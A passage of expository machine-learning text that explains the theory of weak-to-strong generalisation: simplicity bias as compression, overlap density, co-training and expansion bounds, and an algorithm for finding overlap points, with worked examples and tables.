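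Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask when a network will switch from a simple feature to a complex one. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset whose inputs they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost is

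total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

where N is the number of examples. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the rule gives to it. A label predicted with certainty costs nothing, and one that the rule leaves to a coin toss costs one bit. Marty and colleagues propose that a network chooses features roughly as if it were minimising this total.

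Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. If each rule states its confidence accurately, the average cost per label is

- shortcut: −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits
- complex rule: −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits

The complex rule takes 1,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits on each label, so it makes the total description shorter only after about 1,800 / 0.388 ≈ 4,640 examples.

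| Examples | Total with shortcut | Total with complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 bits | 2,081 bits |
| 4,640 | about 2,375 bits | about 2,375 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,890 bits | 2,808 bits |

If the shortcut always predicted the label correctly, encoding the labels would take no bits beyond those needed to describe the shortcut. No amount of data would then make up for the complex rule's 1,800 bits. This fits the original MNIST-CIFAR experiment, in which the digit always predicts the label correctly.

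In the noisy slab data, the simple coordinate leaves 10% of labels to a coin toss, so encoding the labels with it takes an average of 0.1 extra bits per label. If the seven-slab rule took 5,000 more bits to describe, it would give a shorter total description only with more than 50,000 examples. On this account, Shah and colleagues' networks might have learned the slabs from a larger dataset.

To test the idea, Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits a rule takes. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and after each stage measured how badly the network predicted the next batch of labels. Their estimate was the total excess loss before the network reached its final performance. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples.

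This makes the account slightly circular, since it explains a preference for simple features by defining them as the ones networks learn quickly. The account is still testable. Marty and colleagues measured each feature on its own and used those measurements to predict which one would win when they competed.

The competition used altered MNIST images, and the task was to classify each digit as smaller or larger than five. The digit's colour was a simple but less reliable clue. Some versions also had a small watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to the digit's shape when trained on more. With still more data, they switched from shape to the watermark if it was available.

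Across the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which is impressive for such a simple theory. Making the colour less reliable made networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more watermark patterns made them switch away from shape later. However, real networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. The images also contained only a few easily separated features, whereas language data is much messier.

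The watermark example also shows that a preference for simple features can be useful. Shape determines the answer, and the watermark may stop predicting it on images from a new source. In that setting, collecting more data made the network worse on new kinds of image, while limiting the data kept it relying on shape.

In this account, pretraining reduces the number of bits a network must learn from the labels, because a pretrained network already contains much of what it needs to compute a complex feature. If pretraining reduced the complex rule in the example from 2,000 bits to 400, the network would switch to it after about 515 examples instead of 4,640. The same feature can therefore require many more bits for a small model than for a large pretrained one, even when both learn from the same labels.

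## How can labels based on easy features teach a student the hard ones?

Weak labels can teach a student a hard feature if that feature appears in the same data points as an easy one. The teacher uses the easy feature to label these points correctly, and the student can learn that the hard feature goes with the same label. The student can then use the hard feature to label points that lack the easy one, where the teacher does no better than chance. Shin and colleagues, who proposed this mechanism, call points with both features overlap points and call their share of the dataset the overlap density.

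### Four kinds of data point

If every input has an easy part and a hard part, and either can be empty, there are four kinds of data point. For a teacher that reads single words and a student that also understands irony, they look like this:

| Kind | Example | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | "Terrible food." | Usually right |
| Overlap | "Terrible service. Our soup arrived before Christmas, and we had ordered it in October." | Usually right |
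| Hard-only | "Our soup arrived before Christmas. We had ordered it in October." | A guess |
| Neither | "We went on Tuesday." | A guess |

Shin and colleagues write ε₁ for the teacher's error rate on points that contain an easy pattern and ε₂ for its error rate on the rest, and they assume that ε₁ is much smaller than ε₂. They mostly ignore points with neither an easy nor a hard pattern, which is reasonable because no model in the comparison can do better than guess on them.

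The teacher can't tell an overlap point from an easy-only one, so the difference matters only to the student.

### How the hard feature gets its label

The mechanism works in three steps:

1. The teacher finds the word "terrible" in an overlap review and labels the review bad. The label is correct, although the teacher missed the irony.
2. The student trains on the review and its label. It can detect both the word and the irony, and over many such reviews it learns that each of them goes with "bad".
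3. The student then meets an ironic review without the word "terrible". The teacher could only guess here, but the student labels the review bad.

The second step is the doubtful one. The word already explains the label, and networks often ignore a complex feature when a simpler one is enough to do that. For now, suppose that the student learns both.

Hard-only reviews can't teach the student about irony because their labels are close to random, so irony goes with "good" about as often as with "bad". Shin and colleagues conclude that how well a student can learn the hard pattern depends on the number of overlap points, not on the size of the dataset.

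Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews, and the teacher is wrong on 5% of those with an easy feature and 50% of those without. The student does no better than its teacher where there is an easy feature, but it gets 90% of the hard-only reviews right:

| Kind | Reviews | Teacher correct | Student correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Overlap | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Hard-only | 200 | 100 | 180 |
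| Total | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 940 (94%) |

If the strong ceiling is 97%, PGR is (94 − 86) / (97 − 86) = 8/11, or about 0.73.

In this dataset, 600 reviews contain the hard feature, and 480 of them (80%) have correct labels, which is enough for a student to learn what the feature means. If we replace the 400 overlap reviews with easy-only ones, the weak labels are still 86% accurate, but only 200 reviews contain the hard feature. Half of those have the wrong label, so the student can learn nothing about the hard feature from them. It would score about 86% on the original mix of reviews, for a PGR of 0.

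The example assumes the teacher's errors on hard-only reviews are like coin tosses, but a real word-reading teacher might call every review good unless it contains a negative word. If irony appears only in bad reviews, this teacher mislabels every hard-only review. Its errors then follow a rule the student can learn: irony means "bad" next to the word "terrible" and "good" everywhere else. A student that learned this rule would copy its teacher and gain nothing. Shin and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes the teacher is wrong on at most half of the hard-only points in each class.

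### A test on artificial data

Shin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data in which they knew what every point contained. Each point was a list of 40 numbers, 20 for the easy part and 20 for the hard part. The teacher and the student were both logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers. To make the second part hard, the researchers replaced it with zeros in the teacher's input. They fixed the numbers of easy-only and hard-only points at 100 each and added overlap points five at a time.

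The student's results matched the pattern that the mechanism predicts. It outperformed its teacher mainly on hard-only test points, where the teacher did no better than chance. On easy-only points, the student started out worse and gradually caught up. On overlap points, it also started out worse but eventually overtook the teacher because it could use both the easy and hard parts.

However, the student trained only on the overlap points, so each step gave it more training data as well as more overlap. It may have started poorly simply because it had so few examples. In two further experiments, Shin and colleagues found that more data was not enough without overlap. Training the student on growing numbers of easy-only points made it no better at hard-only points. Growing numbers of hard-only points didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy.

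A third experiment comes closer to varying the density itself. Shin and colleagues replaced a share of the student's overlap points with other points, without changing the total. Hard-only points made the student much worse. Easy-only points did little harm in small numbers, but made the student clearly worse once they were 30% or more of its training set. They attribute this to the student relying too heavily on the easy feature. The result suggests that the proportion of overlap points matters as well as their number, whereas in the simplest version of the mechanism only the number matters and easy-only points are harmless.

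The test was also undemanding, because the hard part was no more complex for the student than the easy part. Both were 20 numbers with a linear relation to the label, and the hard part was hard only because the researchers hid it from the teacher. Irony is much more complex than a single word, so a student choosing between those two features would have a stronger reason to rely on the easy one. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it overcomes simplicity bias.

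### Co-training

Using one feature to label data for another is a much older idea than weak-to-strong generalisation. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, applied it to web pages, which they could describe by the words on the page or by the words in links that point to it. They call these descriptions two "views" of the same page. For example, if a link contains the phrase "my advisor", the page it leads to probably belongs to a university faculty member. A classifier that uses link text can therefore label pages for a classifier that uses page text, which may then learn that "research interests" is also a sign of a faculty page. The second classifier can label pages for the first in the same way.

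Blum and Mitchell tried this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. The classifiers had to recognise course home pages, starting with only 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier picked the unlabelled page it was most confident was a course home page and the three it was most confident were not, and added all four, with its labels, to a shared training set.

| Classifier | Error with 12 labelled pages | Error after co-training |
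|---|---|---|
| Page words | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link words | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22%. The classifier that read page text improved most. Blum and Mitchell suggest that the one that read links improved less because links contain too few words. The error rates are averages over five random splits of one dataset, so the exact figures don't mean much, but halving the error with no new human labels is striking.

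They also prove that co-training works if either view alone is enough to classify every page correctly and the views are independent once the correct label is known. Among course pages, for example, the words in the links must not help predict the words on the page.

Under the second assumption, the first classifier's errors act as random noise in the second classifier's training labels. Suppose the link classifier misses 20% of course pages. If the views are independent, those pages are a random 20% with respect to their text, so the errors cancel out. Blum and Mitchell show that the first classifier need only be slightly better than chance. Given enough unlabelled pages, the second can then reach any desired accuracy, provided its learning method can cope with random label errors.

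In terms of overlap, the link words are the easy feature, the page words are the hard one, and every page is an overlap point. Weak-to-strong training is less symmetrical because the teacher can't use the hard feature even when the student has learned it, so labels pass only from teacher to student. Its data also includes some points that lack one of the features.

Independence is also a strong assumption for real data. Reviewers who write "terrible" may be less likely than others to be ironic, and Blum and Mitchell themselves doubt that the assumption is plausible. Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced it with a much weaker assumption, called expansion, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, and later work applied expansion to weak-to-strong training.

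### Expansion and robustness

Expansion is a condition on how well two groups of data points are connected. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) first give each input x a set of neighbours, N(x). For example, the neighbours of a review could be all its fluent paraphrases. For a group of inputs U, N(U) contains every neighbour of every member.

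Take two groups of data points, A and B. They satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every part U of B that makes up more than a share q of it,

P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

Here P(U | B) is the share of B that lies in U, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that has a neighbour in U. If c is 0.8 and q is 0.1, then for any half of B, more than 40% of A must have a neighbour in that half. The condition doesn't apply to parts that make up 10% of B or less. A large c means that no sizeable part of B is cut off from A.

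The student also has to treat neighbours alike. For a classifier f, Lang and colleagues define

r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ is in N(x))

This is the probability that the classifier gives a random neighbour of x a different answer from the one it gives x. The classifier is η-robust at x if this probability is at most η. With η = 0.1, it gives a different answer for at most a tenth of the neighbours, weighted by how common they are.

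Expansion and robustness together penalise copying the teacher's errors. Suppose a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours. A robust student that copies the wrong label also gets most of the neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with their training labels. It can fit the labels better overall by not copying the error.

This argument depends on the student as well as the data. Lang and colleagues give the example of a teacher that labels film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often, and it gives no label if there is a tie. A student that works from word counts can copy this teacher perfectly by giving every other word a weight of zero. A linear classifier that works from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning,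 can't fit the teacher's labels as exactly.

Lang and colleagues tested that second student on film reviews from the website IMDb. They used language models to write paraphrases, which served as neighbours, and estimated how well the mislabelled reviews were connected to the correctly labelled ones. They then calculated an upper bound on the student's error and compared it with the worst error in five training runs. For reviews that the teacher had labelled, the results were:

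| Correct answer | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student made far fewer mistakes than its teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was strong, and did slightly worse than its teacher on positive reviews, where expansion was weaker. Both results match the theory, which is encouraging, but two cases are not many. The values of c are also rough, because finding the worst-connected part of a group is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues used a heuristic search, so the true c could be lower.

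The student could also classify reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, most of which presumably contain neither word. Its highest error rate on these was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels based on two words had taught it to use other signs of a reviewer's opinion. This is close to the overlap mechanism in real text, although SentenceBERT probably already represented those signs before the student saw any labels.

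### The overlap theorem

Shin and colleagues apply expansion to overlap points that the teacher labels correctly and hard-only points that it labels wrongly. The two soup reviews in the first table could be neighbours from these two groups, since they differ in little more than the phrase "Terrible service". A robust student that has learned to label the first one bad will also label the second one bad, whatever label the teacher gave it.

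The theorem considers one class at a time, such as all the bad reviews. In its simplest form, a robust student gives all neighbours of a point the same answer. Write

- D for the share of hard-only points on which student and teacher disagree
- a for the share of correctly labelled overlap points on which they disagree
- r for the share of correctly labelled overlap points at which the student isn't robust

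Then

student's error on hard-only points ≤ D + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − a − r)

With two possible answers, most of the proof is bookkeeping. Let R be the share of hard-only points that the teacher gets wrong and the student gets right. Student and teacher disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so the student must be wrong and the teacher right on a share D − R. Both are wrong on a share ε₂ − R. Adding these gives the student's total error:

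(D − R) + (ε₂ − R) = D + ε₂ − 2R

We still need to show that R is large. The student is both right and robust on at least a fraction 1 − a − r of the correctly labelled overlap points. By expansion, the neighbours of these points make up at least a fraction c(1 − a − r) of the mislabelled hard-only points. The student gives those neighbours the same correct answer. Mislabelled points are a fraction ε₂ of all hard-only points, so R is at least cε₂(1 − a − r). Substituting this bound gives the theorem.

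Suppose the teacher guesses on hard-only points, so its error there is ε₂ = 0.5, and let c = 0.9, a = 0.02 and r = 0.03. The student then corrects at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the teacher's mistakes on these points. If the student disagrees with the teacher on half of the hard-only points, its error on them is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.855 = 0.145.

Shin and colleagues prove a second bound for teachers that can decline to answer, like the one that counted two words. If the teacher leaves hard-only points unlabelled, then

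student's error on hard-only points ≤ r′ + max(q, d / (c(1 − ε₁)))

where r′ is the share of hard-only points at which the student isn't robust and d is its disagreement with the teacher on overlap points. This version uses expansion in the other direction, from hard-only points to correctly labelled overlap points. A robust student that misjudges a hard-only review also misjudges its overlap neighbours, where the mistake shows up as disagreement with a correct label. Little disagreement on overlap points therefore means few mistakes on hard-only ones. With r′ = 0.03, q = 0.05, d = 0.06, c = 0.8 and ε₁ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.03 + 0.06/0.76, or about 11%.

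Shin and colleagues describe the benefit as a function of overlap density, but neither formula includes that density. Expansion compares shares within each group, so in this simple form, doubling the number of overlap points without changing their distribution leaves c the same. The theorem supports the weaker claim that a student can correct its teacher on hard-only points if those points are well connected to overlap points. A higher density could still help by giving the student more chances to learn the hard feature, but the theorem doesn't cover training.

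The robustness assumption is a bigger limitation. A student that relies only on the word "terrible" changes its answer when the word is removed, so it isn't robust at the overlap review about the soup. If it behaves like this on most overlap reviews, r is close to 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. A student can be robust on these reviews only if it already uses the irony or something else that remains without the word. Assuming robustness is therefore close to assuming that the student has learned the hard feature. The theorem bounds the error of any student that meets its conditions, but it doesn't show that training on weak labels will produce one.

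## If the easy feature explains the labels, why learn the hard one?

The overlap mechanism seems to conflict with simplicity bias. When an ironic review also contains the word "terrible", that word is enough to explain the teacher's label. Once the student has learned the word, the review hardly changes its weights, an effect called gradient starvation. A student that never learns to use the irony will do no better than its teacher on hard-only reviews.

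This problem is worse with weak labels than with correct ones. With correct labels, recognising irony would help the student on reviews where the word is misleading. Weak labels depend only on the easy part of the input, so with unlimited labels and training, a student that can copy its teacher fits them best by ignoring the irony.

The mechanism can still work because real students have limited data and training. A student may learn the hard feature before it has finished learning the easy one, or it may already have the hard feature from pretraining.

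### A student with two weights

A very small linear model shows how a student can pick up a hard feature that it doesn't need. Suppose every bad review is an overlap point with an easy feature of size a and a hard feature of size b, and has the label 1. Good reviews are the mirror image, with features −a and −b and the label −1. The student multiplies the features by two weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds the results. It fits every label if

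w₁a + w₂b = 1

One solution is w₁ = 1/a and w₂ = 0, which ignores the hard feature. But gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero doesn't find this solution. Every review pushes the two weights in the ratio a to b, so they keep that ratio throughout training. With squared error, training ends at the smallest weights that fit the labels:

w₁ = a / (a² + b²) and w₂ = b / (a² + b²)

A bad review with only the hard feature then gets the score

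w₂b = b² / (a² + b²)

This score is always positive, so the student classifies the review correctly. But if the easy feature is much larger, the score is tiny, and a little noise can make it negative. For the last column of the table, we assume that the rest of the review adds a random amount to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Easy size a | Hard size b | Score of a hard-only review | Accuracy with noise |
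|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0099 | 57.8% |

In Shin and colleagues' artificial data, the easy and hard parts were equally simple for the student, so that case is close to the first row. Irony in a real review is probably closer to the last row for a student that has to learn it from scratch.

Adding easy-only reviews weakens the student's use of the hard feature. To fit a review with features a and 0, the student needs w₁a = 1. The overlap reviews then require w₂b = 0, so a student that fits everything gives the hard feature no weight. This only happens at the end of training, though. If a = b = 1 and the data has equal numbers of overlap and easy-only reviews, w₂ first rises to about 0.27, then falls back to zero as w₁ approaches 1. If training stops early, the student keeps some weight on the hard feature. This is consistent with Shin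 and colleagues' finding that their student got worse when easy-only points made up a large share of its training data.

### A hard feature that cancels out

The linear example assumes that the hard feature always points the same way for a given label, but sometimes it doesn't. For example, diners complain about soup that is too hot and soup that is too cold. A model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per degree can't predict both kinds of complaint.

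Oh and colleagues study data with this property. Each input has three patches in random order. Two patches contain signals that depend on the label, and the third contains random noise. Each class has an easy signal, μ, that always looks the same, and a hard signal that appears as ν half the time and as its opposite, −ν, the other half. An input can have two easy signals, two hard ones or one of each. Inputs with one of each are the overlap points.

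The teacher applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results, so if it adds two points for ν, it has to subtract two for −ν. During training, ν and −ν push its weights in opposite directions and largely cancel, so it learns almost nothing about the hard signal. On a hard-only input, the two signals may have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves only noise. If they have the same sign, they count against the correct class as often as for it. Oh and colleagues prove that any teacher of this kind is wrong on exactly half of hard-only inputs, however long it trains.

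The student has one layer of filters, each followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative responses with zero. One filter can therefore respond to ν and another to −ν, and both can count towards the same class. Two filters per class are enough for perfect accuracy.

The student starts from random weights, so some filters respond slightly to ν and others to −ν. A filter that responds to ν gives zero for −ν, so inputs with −ν don't weaken that response. Whether the response grows depends on how often ν appears with the correct label.

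In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 30% of inputs are overlap points and 30% are hard-only. Suppose the teacher labels every overlap point correctly. In 100 inputs:

- The 30 overlap points contain 30 hard signals, all with correct labels.
- The 30 hard-only points contain 60 hard signals, 30 with correct labels and 30 with wrong ones.

Correct labels outnumber wrong ones 60 to 30, so the student can learn the hard signal. Without the overlap points, the count would be 30 to 30, and their effects on the student would cancel out.

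### Too few weak labels, or too many

Signals recur across many inputs, but each input has its own noise. With few inputs, the student fits its labels mainly by memorising this noise. Its confidence in a label therefore depends mostly on the noise rather than the easy signal, so overlap points don't lose their influence early, and the student can keep learning the hard signal from them.

For this case, Oh and colleagues prove that the student ends up fitting every weak label, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy on new inputs depends on the quantity

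n × p² × ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ × d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p is the share of overlap points, ‖ν‖ is the strength of the hard signal, σ is the strength of the noise and d is the number of values in each patch. If this quantity is above a certain constant, the memorised noise is harmless and the student's error is close to zero. If it is below another constant, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only points. With 30% hard-only points, that is at least 3.6%, compared with about 15% for the teacher.

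Overlap density appears explicitly in this result but not in Shin and colleagues' bound. It is squared, so doubling the share of overlap points helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels. Doubling the strength of the hard signal helps as much as having 16 times as many labels.

The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, but it fits the simulation. The quantity is about 0.5 with 75 labels, where the student failed to improve on its teacher, and about 13.5 with 2,000, where it succeeded. The theorem also requires overlap points to outnumber hard-only points by a large factor. The simulation worked with equal numbers of the two, so this condition is probably stricter than necessary.

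With many more labels, the student learns the signals before it memorises much noise, so it can overrule the teacher's wrong labels early in training. In the simulation, the easy signal initially pushes the student's weights about five times as hard as the hard signal does, counting both its strength and how often it appears with the correct label. But as in the linear example, a weak response to the hard signal is enough to overrule wrong labels if the noise is weaker still.

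Simplicity bias probably contributes to the later decline, when wrong labels come to dominate training. The easy feature soon makes the student confident about overlap points, so those points stop influencing training. The student then learns about the hard feature mostly from hard-only points, half of which have wrong labels. In this account, overlap points can teach the hard feature only for a limited time, and training for longer can undo the gain.

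This theory gives the most complete answer here, because its easy and hard features compete in the same inputs and its student learns by ordinary gradient descent. But the competition is fairly mild, since the hard signal in the simulation is nearly as strong as the easy one (0.35 compared with 0.4) and a single layer of ReLUs can detect it. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored features that required a much more complicated rule.

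### Bright and dim digits

Oh and colleagues also tested their account on MNIST images. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their normal brightness and left 0 to 3 unchanged. They replaced the border of each image with random noise, then joined two images side by side, with both digits even or both odd. The task was to say whether the digits were even or odd. A pair of bright digits is an easy-only input, a pair of dim digits is a hard-only input, and a pair with one of each is an overlap point.

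The teacher was a small network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 pairs with correct labels. The student was a larger convolutional network.

The student's gain rose and then fell as the number of weak labels grew, which matches the theory but is only weak evidence because the runs varied so much. The teacher also isn't linear like the one in the theorem, so the dim digits are hard for it because they are faint, not because opposite signs cancel. It could apparently read some of them. If the pairs are random, about a third contain two dim digits, so a teacher that could only guess on those would score at most about 83%. This one scored about 86%. The overall accuracies also don't show whether the student's gain came from pairs of dim digits.

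### Hard features from pretraining

Oh and colleagues' student learns the hard feature from scratch, but a pretrained student may already represent it. In the linear example with a = 10, increasing b from 1 to 10 raises the score of a hard-only review from about 0.01 to 0.5. Pretraining could have a similar effect by making irony as prominent in the student's activations as individual words. The weak labels would be the same, but the student could use the hard feature with much smaller weights.

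Moniri and Hassani analyse an extreme version, in which the student already has the hard feature before it sees any weak labels. They use the example of learning to hold a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are fairly easy to learn but specific to that language. Logical reasoning is harder to learn, but a model can acquire it from other tasks. In their mathematical model, the correct answer is the sum of an easy and a hard part:

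y = σ_e(x · β_e) + σ_h(x · β_h)

Here β_e and β_h are directions in the input, and σ_e and σ_h are functions that turn the input's position along each direction into a number.

The two parts differ in their information exponent, which measures how hard it is to find a direction from examples. The exponent is the lowest degree among the non-constant terms when the function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For normally distributed z, the function z has exponent 1, z² − 1 has exponent 2 and z³ − 3z has exponent 3. With exponent 1, the answer tends to rise or fall along the direction, so even the first training step can detect it. With a higher exponent, the rises and falls cancel out, leaving no overall trend.

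Moniri and Hassani assume the easy part has exponent 1 and the hard part has a higher one. The teacher starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct labels. They prove that the teacher picks up the easy direction but not the hard one. The student starts with the hard direction in its weights. After one step on the teacher's labels, it picks up the easy direction and keeps the hard one.

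This avoids the conflict with simplicity bias rather than resolving it, because the student learns the easy feature from its teacher and gets the hard one from pretraining, so the weak labels don't have to teach it. An analysis of a single step is also weak evidence about real fine-tuning, and Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard direction. Their result is about which directions are present in the weights, so it doesn't show that the student's answers are more accurate. Their simulations test only their ridge regression results.

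### Narrowing the search

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining gives the student less. It doesn't identify the direction the student needs for a task, but it does identify a subspace, a smaller set of directions, that contains it. For example, pretraining might narrow the search from 10,000 input dimensions to 100.

The reward is modelled as the sum of several tasks, each with its own direction. The teacher is a small network that specialises in one task and has almost learned that task's direction. The student is a larger network with a separate group of neurons for each task. It trains on inputs that come almost entirely from the relevant subspace, which stands in for a language model generating its own examples of the task. The student also transforms the teacher's outputs mathematically, which makes the direction easier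 to find.

Awano and Suzuki prove two main results about this student:

- **It learns the target direction quickly.** Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about s^(3/2) examples, where s is the dimension of the subspace. With s = 100, that is about 1,000. A method that draws inputs equally from all 10,000 dimensions would need at least about 10,000.
- **It keeps the features for its other tasks.** This requires those tasks to have more neurons than the target task, to count for less in the reward, or both.

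They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels for the target task, with inputs from all directions, can overwrite features that resemble the target.

In a simulation with two tasks, the weak-to-strong student trained for 10,000 steps. Target neurons with a favourable starting position reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect, and the other task's neurons stayed at about 1.0 with their own. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons still hadn't converged, but the other task's neurons had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction. The weak-to-strong student also had more relevant inputs and transformed labels, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

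Awano and Suzuki suggest that their result could explain why Burns and colleagues' reward models improved after extra training on predicting task-related text, since this training may have focused the student on the relevant inputs. Their theory also gives some mathematical support to the idea that weak labels make knowledge from pretraining more salient.

The result does less to explain how a student outperforms its teacher. In the theorem, the student can't find the target direction more accurately than the teacher's errors allow. It outperforms the teacher only because it also has information about other tasks. That advantage might not appear in its answers, because the analysis covers training only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki note that fitting the output layer to the teacher's labels would drive the weights on the other tasks to zero.

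The training objective also leaves out gradient starvation, because it rewards the student for a larger output in the direction of the label, however well the student already fits. Overlap points would therefore never lose their influence.

### A good starting point

Yao and colleagues treat pretraining as the student's starting point and prove that the student can fail if that starting point is poor. In their model, the answer depends on a single direction in the input, through a function with an information exponent of at least 3. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the true direction. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student starting from such a direction makes essentially no progress when the number of labels is proportional to the number of dimensions. This holds even if all the labels are correct, so the strong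 ceiling is then worse than the weak teacher.

They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts in a region where weak labels can guide it. In this region, they prove that the pull towards the truth is at least

μD² − φD

where D is the student's distance from the truth, μ depends on the task and φ limits how much the teacher's errors can distort training. The pull is certain to be in the right direction while D is greater than φ/μ. Closer than that, the teacher's errors may dominate.

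The proof guarantees success only for starting points close to the truth, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on which of three example functions is used. In simulations, starting points up to about 50 degrees away worked.

The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its teacher only if the teacher is outside the region. Suppose the teacher is inside it. A student identical to the teacher already fits every weak label, so training doesn't change it. The formula then implies that the teacher's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ. But the theorem's upper bound on the student's final squared distance is at least 2φ²/μ², which is at least twice the teacher's squared distance.

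The simulations are more encouraging. A student that started with a correlation of 0.1 with the true direction never beat its teacher. Students that started at 0.7 or above quickly beat theirs, then slowly drifted back towards the teacher's level with further training.

In tests on real language models, roughly the first 15 of the 154 Pythia snapshots did not outperform their teacher. On harmlessness data, the accuracy of a linear probe on a snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in how well that snapshot did as a student. Probe accuracy predicted student performance better than pretraining loss did, although these students were themselves linear classifiers.

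Yao and colleagues' theory has only one feature to learn, so it can't show what happens when an easy feature competes with a hard one.

### When simplicity bias helps

Simplicity bias helps a student when the truth is simpler for it than the teacher's errors, and hurts when the errors are simpler. Marty and colleagues' compression account shows how the balance can shift. Suppose the teacher's labels are 86% accurate. The student can learn the teacher's rule, which matches every label, or the true rule, which matches 86% of them and needs corrections averaging about 0.58 bits per label to reproduce them all.

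In one case, pretraining has made irony and other clues to meaning easy to use, so the true rule takes only 300 bits to describe. The teacher's errors depend on odd combinations of words, so its rule takes 5,000 bits. With fewer than about 4,700 / 0.584 ≈ 8,000 labels, the true rule gives the shorter total description, so simplicity bias favours it. With more labels, copying the teacher gives the shorter description, which fits the theories and experiments in which more weak labels eventually made students worse.

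Now suppose instead that the teacher's rule is the shorter one. The student has no useful representation of irony, so the true rule takes 5,000 bits. The teacher's rule, which calls a review bad if it contains a negative word and good otherwise, takes 300. Copying the teacher now takes fewer bits however many labels there are. Burns and colleagues created an extreme case by putting the teacher's answer in the prompt.

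How hard a feature is to learn depends on the student, so the same weak labels could teach one model to answer correctly and another to copy the teacher's mistakes. This may be part of why Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer errors. But pretraining on human writing could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to learn.

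## How can overlapping points be found in real data?

Overlap points are difficult to find because no measure of difficulty distinguishes them from easy-only points. "Terrible food" and the review that combines "Terrible service" with the late soup are easy for both models, and the teacher's label and confidence don't reveal the irony in the second review.

Shin and colleagues identify overlap points by their resemblance to hard-only points. An overlap point shares its hard feature with hard-only points, so it should resemble them more than an easy-only point does. Hard-only points are simpler to find because the teacher should be unsure about them, so the method finds them first and then looks for confidently labelled points that resemble them. It needs no correct labels beyond those used to train the teacher.

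### The detection algorithm

The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each point, record the teacher's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. On a yes-or-no task this lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Sort the confidences and use change-point detection to choose a threshold.
3. Call every point at or below the threshold hard-only.
4. Give each remaining point x an overlap score, the largest value of |x · h| for any hard-only point h. Here x · h is the inner product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of the two points and adds up the results.
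5. Sort these scores and choose a second threshold in the same way. Points at or above it are overlap points, and the rest are easy-only.

Change-point detection finds the place where the average of a sequence shifts. Suppose the sorted confidences are 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96. Cutting between 0.55 and 0.90 leaves two groups, each with values close to its average, so the threshold goes there. Shin and colleagues suggest K-means clustering, which groups nearby values, as an alternative.

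Three points are enough to run the algorithm by hand. The first coordinate of each point is the easy feature and the second is the hard one. The teacher multiplies the first coordinate by 3, ignores the second, and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function.

| Point | Teacher's confidence | Overlap score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0 | Easy-only |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | not needed | Hard-only |
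| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 1 | Overlap |

The teacher is equally confident about (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the first threshold can't separate them. The overlap scores can, because (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0 and (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 1.

The score uses absolute values because the two classes may be mirror images of each other. An overlap point from the opposite class, (−1, −1), has an inner product of −1 with (0, 1). Its hard feature is as strong as that of (1, 1), so the two points should get the same score.

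### Which representation to compare

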